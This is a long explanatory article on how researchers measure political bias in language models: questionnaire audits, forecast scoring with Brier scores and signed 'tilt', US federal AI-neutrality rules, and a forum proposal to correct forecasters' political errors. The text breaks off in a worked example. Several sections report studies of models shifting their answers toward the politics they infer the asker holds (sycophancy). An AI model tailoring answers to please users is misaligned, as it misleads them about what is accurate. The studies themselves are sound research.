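# Measuring political bias in language models by scoring their forecasts

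## What political bias means for opinions and for forecasts

Many people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about elections, taxes, wars and immigration, so researchers have tested whether the answers lean towards one political side. Most of these audits put opinion questions to a model and place its replies on a left-right scale. They frequently find a slight lean to the left. Another kind of test asks the model to forecast the probability of events such as a candidate winning an election or a bill passing. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can check whether the model's errors tend to favour one political side.

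Both kinds of test go under the name of political bias, but they measure different things.

### Positions, slant and one-sided error

Political bias most commonly means that a model expresses opinions closer to one party's than to another's. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that scores how well a person's views match each party's programme. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scale as American politicians and voters by having the models respond to 1,221 congressional votes, 1,749 Supreme Court cases and 46 survey questions.

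Studies like these can show where a model stands politically, but not where an unbiased model would stand. Aldahoul and colleagues note that bias in statistics is the difference between an estimate and the truth, so political bias ought to be a distance from neutrality, which has no clear definition. They report that political scientists therefore avoid the phrase "political bias" and study ideology, meaning a pattern of expressed positions. Neutrality could be defined as the midpoint between two parties or as the view of the median voter, but these definitions can give different results for the same model, and the midpoint moves whenever a party does. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* likewise finds no definition of neutrality that is widely accepted across disciplines.

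A model can also present an issue in a slanted way without stating an opinion. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) study answers in which every claim is accurate but the choice of facts is slanted. They gave a model articles from NBC News, Fox News and a centrist writer about a special election in North Carolina, and asked how the Republican winner's ties to Donald Trump had affected the result. The answer focused on Trump's election-eve rally and the mobilised Republican base.

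Someone has to decide whether an answer is slanted. Lai and colleagues had five people judge each of 594 facts, and the judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. OpenAI's rubric, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), lists five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing political questions without good reason. A second model grades the answers, and even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not get a perfect score. Anthropic compares replies to 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that two AI graders agreed on 92% of even-handedness ratings, while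 human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. That agreement is decent, but graders can apply a debatable rubric consistently, and Anthropic itself writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

Another study, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, relies on users' perceptions and finds that people overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as slanted to the left. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares a model's supposedly neutral text with what the same model writes for each side of the topic, and explicitly does not assess whether any of those positions is correct. All of these methods measure bias against either somebody's judgement or the model's own output.

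Factual errors that favour one side are a different matter, because there the yardstick can be the world. Take *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), which tested how models handle false claims about German parties. A GPT model tended to reject falsehoods about the far-right AfD more strongly than falsehoods about other parties, and did so even where its own knowledge was weak. A model that corrects false claims about one party and lets them pass about another is making mistakes with a political direction, and one can show this without settling what neutrality is. (The direction here is not simply left against right. Among the questions where the model firmly held the correct belief, the AfD had the highest rate of rejection at 57%, but the left-wing party Die Linke came close behind at 52%.)

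*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' guesses about partisans' views with real survey answers. The models overestimated Republican positions and underestimated Democratic ones, which put the two parties further apart than they are. These errors are measurable, but their direction needs careful interpretation because it isn't obvious that exaggerating both parties' positions favours either one.

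Of the three meanings, only one-sided factual error has an outside standard of truth, but that doesn't mean it can stand in for the other two. A model could consistently argue one party's case while getting its facts right, or decline every opinion question and still repeatedly make factual errors in that party's favour. There is also some evidence that training a model for truthfulness does not necessarily make it neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score other models' answers during training, on popular datasets of truthful and untruthful statements. The resulting models tended to lean left. Perhaps learning to prefer true statements has that effect, or perhaps the datasets were themselves slanted. Fulay and colleagues raise questions about the datasets but do not establish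 which explanation is correct.

That last worry applies to any test for which someone has to write down the right answers beforehand. When a model makes a numerical forecast, nobody knows the answer yet.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting question is a yes-or-no question about the future with a rule for settling it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example, dated July 1, 2026, of whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 settles it. A political example, from *ForecastBench* (2024), is whether a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election. A resolved question is one whose outcome is known under the rule fixed in advance. Below, p is the forecast probability and y is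 the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)² over all the questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds the squared errors on "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and has to be halved for comparison with the modern score.

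*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them look anything up. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored about 0.216. Small differences in score can therefore make up most of the gap between a forecaster and someone who hasn't read the question.

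The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The score it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. Shading a forecast towards a hoped-for result makes the expected score worse, whichever way the shading goes.

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives probability p happen a share p of the time, so about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely occur. Brier's paper gives an example of poor calibration, a set of 85 rain forecasts that put the chance of rain too high. It rained half the time when the forecasters put the chance between 80% and 100%, and 40% of the time when they put it between 60% and 79%.

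A political test checks for the same kind of error, with left and right in place of wet and dry. The first step is side coding, which labels each question so that outcome 1 favours the left and outcome 0 favours the right. If the original question asks about something the right wants, p becomes 1 − p and y becomes 1 − y. Which side an outcome favours is easy to say for a two-party election and much harder for an inflation figure. The signed error is then p − y, and the tilt is the average signed error. A positive tilt means the forecaster overpredicted outcomes favouring the left.

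Here are four invented questions, worked through:

| Question | Forecast of "yes" | Result | p after side coding | y after side coding | Signed error p − y | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat wins a governor's race | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Republican wins a Senate seat | 0.40 | Yes | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | 0.36 |
| Congress passes a Republican tax cut | 0.70 | Yes | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.09 |
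| Court strikes down a Democratic climate rule | 0.30 | No | 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

The squared errors add up to 0.58, so the Brier score is 0.58 / 4 = 0.145. The signed errors add up to +0.40, so the tilt is +0.40 / 4 = +0.10. A quicker way to calculate the tilt is to subtract the base rate, the share of questions on which the left-favoured outcome occurred, from the average forecast. Here the forecaster gave left-favoured outcomes an average probability of 0.60, and they occurred on half the questions, so the tilt is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10.

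Side coding affects only the signed error. In the tax cut example, the forecaster gave a probability of 0.70 to an event that happened, so the squared error is 0.09 both before and after recoding. The signed error changes from −0.30 to +0.30, because underestimating the chance of a Republican success is the same as overestimating the chance of a Democratic one.

Four questions are too few to support any conclusion. If the Democrat had won that Senate seat, the same four forecasts would have had a tilt of −0.15.

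The Brier score, which forecasting benchmarks already report, can't measure political bias because squaring the errors removes their sign. Suppose there are two side-coded questions, and the left-favoured outcome happened on the first but not on the second. Ann's forecasts are 0.9 and 0.5, so her signed errors are −0.1 and +0.5. Her tilt, the mean of those errors, is +0.20, and her Brier score is (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13. Bob's forecasts are 0.5 and 0.1, so his signed errors are −0.5 and +0.1. His tilt is −0.20, and his Brier score is (0.25 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.13. Ann and Bob tie when ranked by accuracy, even though on average she overrated the left by as much as he overrated the right.

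A forecaster can have zero tilt without being accurate or even calibrated. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which studies weather forecasts, warns that a bad forecast can get a perfect mean error if its errors cancel out. On Ann and Bob's two questions, someone who answered 0 and then 1 would be as wrong as possible both times, with a Brier score of 1, but would have a tilt of zero. A forecaster who is calibrated over a set of questions does have zero tilt on that set, although its errors can still fall unequally on the two sides if the sides have different base rates.

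### The US rules on AI neutrality

In the United States these distinctions now affect government contracts. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows federal agencies to procure only language models developed in accordance with two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

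The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025, with instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies to require both principles in contracts for language models. A vendor that breaches the principles and refuses to correct the breach can lose the contract, and under the order it then pays the costs of decommissioning the model. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

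The rules for showing compliance are looser than the penalties might suggest. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by providing documents. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that these can include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. At a minimum, agencies must ask for a usage policy, summary documentation about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. They may also request the results of the vendor's own tests if they see the need. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing this self-evaluation.

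The two principles call for different measurements. Paired prompts, which Anthropic uses, test for neutrality, and OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as its example of a bias evaluation. A model could do very well on such a test while getting its facts wrong for both sides. Measuring truth-seeking requires comparing the model's answers with the facts, and the memorandum lists accuracy among the benchmark scores an agency can request. OMB evidently considers the principles separable, since it notes in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall (2026) warns against conflating the two, writing that checking whether a model takes the side one likes "confuses partisanship for truth". Hall, a political economist at Stanford, advises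 Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations of this sort.

However, an overall accuracy score, like the Brier score, measures the size of a model's errors but not which party they favour. Neither the order nor the memorandum specifies a test for partisan tilt, and neither mentions forecasts. The demand that models acknowledge uncertainty is close to a demand for calibration, though, and an agency could check both calibration and tilt using a model's answers to one set of resolved political questions.

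## Questionnaire audits and what changes their answers

Most of the evidence that language models lean left comes from questionnaires written for people. The method is simple and inexpensive. A researcher gives the model a fixed list of political statements, one at a time, with a few permitted answers, then converts the answers to numbers and adds them up to place the model on a scale. The results are fairly consistent, but a model's position can depend on the wording, the language, the choice of questionnaire and who the asker claims to be.

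### From answers to a position

The most popular instrument is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Each answer carries a weight on an economic axis, from left to right, or on a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The arithmetic appears in full in a paper by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one towards neither. If E and S are the sums of the weights on the two axes, then

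economic position = E / 8 + 0.38

social position = S / 19.5 + 2.41

Both axes of the map run from −10 to +10, and negative numbers mean left and libertarian. When GPT-4o took the test in English, its economic weights summed to −48.5 on average over four runs, so its economic position was −48.5 / 8 + 0.38 = −5.68.

Models nearly always score left of centre. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models in English, Spanish and French, and all fifteen economic positions were left of centre. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates. The models scored close together, to the left of the average member of parliament. A change of government seems to have little effect on models' answers. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had moved little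 in response to the shifting politics of Washington.

The Political Compass is a poor instrument. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that its makers have published little about how they developed or tested the statements, and that some, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have nothing to do with left and right. They built an alternative from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. They then subtract the left-wing figure from the right-wing one and halve the result, which gives a score between −1 (left) and +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything therefore scores zero. Chatbot-style models leaned left on this measure too, but the Political Compass had exaggerated the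 lean of some, including GPT-3.5. Scores on both instruments changed with the prompt.

### What happens without a forced choice

The fixed answer options also cause problems. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass test to language models, and found that ten used prompts meant to force a choice. When they gave the test to ten models without such prompts, four never produced a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to produce one for about a quarter of the statements.

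In a sample of 100 invalid answers, only 6% were refusals, while 63% gave arguments for both sides. Arguing both sides is a sensible response to a contested statement, but the test doesn't offer it as an option. Röttger and colleagues also put increasing pressure on the models to choose an option, eventually telling them that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models mostly chose one, but the GPT-4 models hardly ever did.

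Small changes of wording changed the answers even when the models did choose an option. GPT-3.5's score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement. That is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same map. When the prompt asked for a blog post or an opinion piece, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on roughly a third of the statements, and never switched the other way. The multiple-choice version may therefore partly measure how readily a model ticks "agree".

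These were models from 2023, and there is some evidence that newer ones answer more consistently. Barmettler cites a 2026 analysis by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing explained under 2%. Even in the 2024 experiments, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten phrasings. The rewording changed GPT-3.5's exact position but still placed it left of centre.

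Surveys can't measure the political positions of base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), base models' answers vary too much with the phrasing of the questions.

### Telling the model who is asking

People sometimes adjust their survey answers to suit the interviewer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether language models do something similar. They gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) the 62 Political Compass statements, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, an ongoing survey that records how real Democrats and Republicans answer.

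The models first answered with no introduction. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 panel questions that had the widest partisan gaps, this time with an opening line added. One version was "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question", and another began with "As a conservative Republican" instead. The questions and the permitted answers stayed the same. The experiment produced 30,990 responses in total.

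For the panel questions, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance to compare a model's answer with each party's answers. This is the average number of steps along the ordered options that one set of answers would have to move to match the other, divided here by the largest number possible. Suppose a question has four options, Democrats split 60/25/10/5 across them, Republicans split 10/20/30/40, and the model picks the first option. The model's distance is (0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 3 = 0.20 from the Democrats and (0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.40 × 3) / 3 = 0.67 from the Republicans, so it is closer to the Democrats on this question.

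With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their average Political Compass answers ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 to +2, and their Typology scores from −0.70 to −0.18 on a scale from −1 to +1. They were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all panel questions and on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan ones.

The conservative opening line moved all six models closer to Republicans than to Democrats on most partisan questions. The share on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by between 28 and 62 percentage points. All but GPT-4o also crossed to the right-hand side of the Political Compass. The progressive line had a much smaller effect. Measured by distance, it moved the models an average of 0.010 to the left, while the conservative line moved them 0.081 to the right.

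Törnberg and Schimmel also took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. They defined the Democrat-coded option for each question as the one whose support among Democrats most exceeded its support among Republicans.

| Opening line | Panel questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Replies naming the Democrat-coded option as the one the asker wanted (average) |
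|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When asked to describe the person behind the plain prompt, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic 94% of the time, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an audit's default prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. On this view, part of the measured lean is accommodation, meaning that the model shifts its answer towards what it infers the asker wants to hear. (The usual name for this in AI research is sycophancy.)

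### A ceiling, or a real lean?

The models' answers were already so close to the Democrats' that they had little room to move further left, so the eight-to-one ratio exaggerates how much more the models adapt to conservatives than to progressives. The two effects differ by much less when each is measured as a share of the possible change. From a baseline of 70–77%, the progressive line produced roughly half of the possible increase, and the conservative line produced between about 40% and 80% of the possible decrease.

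The distance measure limits how close a model can get to a group whose members disagree, because the model gives only one answer. In the invented example, no single answer gets closer to the Democrats than 0.20, so a model that already picks the best-fitting option can't get any closer. The leftward movement is also so small that the ratio is unstable. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged over four repetitions, the mean movement towards the Democrats' answers was 0.000.

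The paper also emphasizes that the models that leaned furthest left at baseline moved furthest right under the conservative line, with a correlation of 0.80. This counts against the idea that left-leaning models resist conservative users, but it can't separate accommodation from a ceiling. The paper acknowledges that a ceiling-and-floor account predicts the same correlation. Arithmetic could produce it too, since models that end up in similar places will have moved further if they started further away. With only six models, a correlation this strong in either direction would turn up about 6% of the time if there were no true relationship.

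The models' answers about what the asker wants are better evidence for accommodation, but a left-leaning model might simply report its own answer as the one the asker wants. The models also rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). It's hard to see why accommodating such a person would produce answers this close to the Democrats'.

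The lean persisted with every non-partisan asker in the experiment, which is the strongest reason to think it is real. An opening line from a university researcher changed each model's share by no more than five points. On the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers away from the Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032 respectively, and introducing a student made almost no difference. Introducing a conservative Republican moved them by 0.469. If the lean were mostly an attempt to please a left-leaning academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed much more of it. A tendency to agree would not explain the lean either, because the Political Compass has 36 right-coded statements and only 20 left-coded ones, so it would have placed such a model on the right.

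"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can sound like a request to answer in character, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They also introduced the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. Neither introduction invites role-play, but the models' answers still shifted in the same lopsided pattern, though by less.

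The experiment supports both a left lean in answers to ordinary askers and a large additional shift when the asker says they are right-wing, but it doesn't show that the shift explains the lean. Because of the shift, a score from one standard prompt is a bad guide to the answers conservative users will get after mentioning their politics.

### Loaded words and other languages

Users can reveal their politics through word choice alone. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on topics from American, British and Australian politics, using pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. Answers to the two versions differed by an average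 of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are not perfect synonyms, so some of the change may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question.

Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points, but that figure is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, the two sides' prompts are separate statements, so a model that tends to agree with any plausible-sounding statement would also produce a gap.

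The same researchers tested models with 2,700 invented user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect. Every model with enough usable answers moved left for users described as liberal and right for users described as conservative. This independently supports accommodation, and it makes it more likely that the near-absence of leftward movement in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment was a ceiling effect.

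The language of the questionnaire also changes models' scores, but not in a consistent direction. In the trilingual test by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-3.5 moved from −5.65 on the economic axis in English to −0.87 in French, nearly to the centre. GPT-5.2 moved away from it, from −5.71 to −7.43, and Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. Relative to English, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings between models reversed in Spanish or French, depending on the axis. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were 0.064 apart on the social axis.

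A bad translation could cause such shifts, so the researchers used machine translation to make new Spanish and French versions. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a handful of statements, 12 remained. Rewording the statements within each language changed the results more. GPT-3.5's rightward move of 2.1 points in Spanish disappeared, and four of the five models now moved left in Spanish, whereas only Mistral Large had clearly done so before. Language also affected scores on a different quiz, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but the pattern of shifts across the models changed again.

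An audit in one language can therefore show that a model gives left-leaning answers to a particular questionnaire in that language, but it is much weaker evidence that one model is to the left of another.

### Asking for a vote

Statements like "the freer the market, the freer the people" are very different from an actual political decision. Barmettler compared models' answers to the 75 policy questions in Switzerland's Smartvote questionnaire with their votes on 48 Swiss national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine models received the official summary of each proposal and had to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main German version, which left eight models.

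Barmettler ranked six parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between a party's position and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means agreement falls with each step to the right. The correlation averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda, where most models agreed most with centrist or centre-right parties. The change between the two instruments was statistically significant across the eight models (p = 0.008), although none of the eight referendum correlations was significant by itself.

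This probably doesn't mean that the left lean disappears in general when a decision is real. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than the others do, so a model that votes no on everything will disagree with them most and look like a centrist. Such votes reflect caution about change, or perhaps just a habit of answering "no", rather than ideology.

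The two instruments differ in more than abstractness. They cover different topics, and Smartvote has a four-point answer scale and compares the models with individual politicians, while the referenda have two options and a comparison with party recommendations. Smartvote isn't all that abstract either, since one of its questions is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler argues that the change of scale can't reverse the direction of the gradient, which seems right, but the experiment can't show which of the other differences reversed it.

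The models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 97.9% of the proposals, and its training data could have included the results of many of these referenda. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but few such votes were available. Memorized results would invalidate a test of forecasts, but they matter less when the test measures which party a model resembles.

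The models' votes on the Swiss proposals also varied with language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of proposals, while Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral's votes were 17% yes in German and 82% yes in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

A larger benchmark from three other countries did not reproduce the centrist result. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, along with each party's votes. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. The models were mostly small or old, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, which may be one reason the results differ from Switzerland's. A tendency to favour yes or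 no regardless of the motion could be another. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing parties, a model inclined to vote "for" will look left-wing, just as a model inclined to vote "against" looks centrist in Switzerland.

The benchmark's prompt tells the model to vote for or against the motion, so the answer is the model's own position rather than a forecast, even though the paper's abstract uses the term "voting predictions". A prediction would have to say whether the motion will pass or how a given party will vote, and it could then be checked against the parliamentary record.

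Chen and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on who is right about a motion. They kept the motion's text fixed, changed only the party named as its proposer, and measured how far the model's rate of support moved from its rate when no party was named. Support tended to fall when the label was a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini showed this strongly in all three countries. Exceptions included Llama 2 7B, which became more supportive under most labels. Since the motion is identical each time, these shifts are better evidence of partiality than agreement with any party's voting record.

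### Rating what a model writes

Some audits let the model write an answer and then rate the text. In Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, June 2026), models answered more than two dozen political questions in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in over 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google and OpenAI told the Post that they could not reproduce the results.

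The Post's 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side. An independent rerun of the test on GPT-5.5 also found about 80% left-only answers under the Post's instructions, but the share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions. Restricting the questions to those on which both parties' voters substantially supported the positions assigned to them lowered the share further, to 16%. AI graders in the same rerun still judged about two-thirds of these answers to be at least somewhat left of centre overall, mostly by a moderate amount. So the word limit seems to explain much of the one-sidedness but not all of the lean.

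These tests used the programming interface, where the model has no information about the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, tested people's own accounts. In the four days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races sent the same election questions twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

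With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This is a small degree of accommodation, and it occurred in ordinary use, without users stating their politics in the prompt. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project warns that these preliminary figures may change. If they hold up, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations shifts its answers much less than the blunt opening lines in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment might suggest, although the two studies differ in models, questions and scales.

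### What each audit treats as neutral

All of these audits need something to compare the model with, and they choose very different things.

| Audit | What the model's answer is compared with |
|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, as used by Röttger and colleagues and Levy Yeyati and colleagues | The centre of a map, which depends on the quiz's choice of statements and weights |
| Törnberg and Schimmel, panel questions | Democrats' and Republicans' answers to surveys from 2017 to 2021 |
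| Barmettler | Swiss politicians' answers, party recommendations and referendum results |
| Chen and colleagues | Parties' recorded votes, and where experts place those parties |
| Schaul | An answer that contains both a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | The same user's answers with memory off |

The choice of standard can decide the result. Gemini did well under the Post's standard partly because it gave both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, while no other model offered an argument in favour. People would disagree about whether that shows balance or a failure of judgement. The standard also can't detect a model that always mentions both sides but always favours the same one.

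Audits can compare a model's answers under different conditions without defining a neutral answer. The answers change when researchers switch memory on or off, change the asker's identity or relabel a motion. The evidence that models respond to political cues is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how far left they are. However, a model could pass all of these tests by being equally one-sided with everybody.

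### Values that no outcome can settle

Despite these problems, questionnaires and writing tests can measure the values a model voices, which forecasts can't measure. One Political Compass statement is that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment. Two people could agree on every forecast of inflation and unemployment and still disagree about which matters more, and no future event would settle it. A few questionnaire items include factual claims, such as those about the effects of a minimum wage, that one can check against published economic findings, but most are about priorities.

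The values that models express matter because people use models to write. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues that also came from real conversations. On more than 70% of the issues, each of the eight models they tested took the same kind of stance in at least half of its responses. Sometimes that stance was neutral, and sometimes a consistent stance is what most people would want, as with domestic violence. But the models also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and consistently against the death penalty, on which Democratic voters were almost evenly split.

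Survey data from a voting website were available for 20 of the issues. On 17 of these, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Röttger and colleagues caution that the 20 issues may not be typical of American politics. They also take no position on the cause. A model may support same-sex marriage because its training rewards fairness and kindness, not because it prefers the party that shares the position. Either cause would have much the same effect on a reader who wanted a balanced essay.

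Tests of a model's writing don't check whether its forecasts are also politically slanted. *IssueBench* sorted real political prompts into topics and found six clusters of questions about future events, including one about the date and likely winners of the next British general election, but left all six out of the benchmark.

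## The proposal to infer political bias from forecasting errors

"Political alignment of LLMs" is a post by a user called Leonid on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. It proposes estimating a forecaster's political bias from the pattern of its past errors and subtracting that bias from its new forecasts. Leonid says this worked on people in a contest run by a US intelligence agency and suggests adapting it to language models. The post asks for feedback and reports no results for any model, so the case for the method rests on the contest, the mathematics and how similar methods have done elsewhere.

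### The contest

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched the *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2* in May 2019. Its sample questions include North Korean missile tests, the price of gold and the Polish parliamentary election. Entrants received a stream of forecasts from a crowd of hundreds of non-experts and could add any other data. They competed against a benchmark that IARPA computed from the same crowd's forecasts.

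Leonid recalls 500 forecasters, 300 questions and a $250,000 reward for improving on IARPA's algorithm by at least 20%. This largely matches the official page (IARPA scored 304 questions), except that $250,000 was the total prize money. A 20% improvement was the top tier of a bonus scheme worth up to $120,000, which the leading entrants shared. The winner received $69,923.08, which is exactly the $33,000 first prize plus 4/13 of $120,000. The bonus pool could reach $120,000 only if the winner had beaten the benchmark by 20%, so someone did achieve the improvement Leonid describes. IARPA lists the winners by username and none of them is "Leonid", so the post is the only evidence that Leonid won.

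The post also calls correcting for forecasters' biases one of the most effective techniques behind the win. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. After an earlier contest, IARPA reported that no entry had significantly beaten the benchmark. It saw very little left to gain from the usual techniques of giving accurate forecasters more weight, favouring recent forecasts and pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. A 20% improvement therefore probably required a new technique.

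But that something needn't have been a correction for politics. IARPA removed the forecasters' identities from the data, and doesn't mention party in its description of what entrants received. Leonid could have found groups of forecasters who made the same mistakes, and corrected for those mistakes, without learning what else the members of each group had in common. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a language model favours the left, even if it makes no difference to someone who only wants better forecasts.

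### Charge times bias

Leonid models a politically driven error as

Error = Cj · Bi

where Cj is the political charge of question j and Bi is the bias of forecaster i. Political charge is how strongly left-leaning and right-leaning forecasters diverge on a question. Whether it will rain in Paris tomorrow has almost none, while whether inflation will rise under the Trump administration has a lot. Both C and B can be lists of numbers, which allows a forecaster to have several separate biases, but one number each is enough to show how the model works.

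The charge is positive when left-leaning forecasters give "yes" a higher probability than right-leaning forecasters do, and negative when the reverse is true. Carol has a bias of +0.2 and Dave −0.2. They forecast three invented events, each with a true probability of 50%, so the expected error on each is the forecast minus 0.5.

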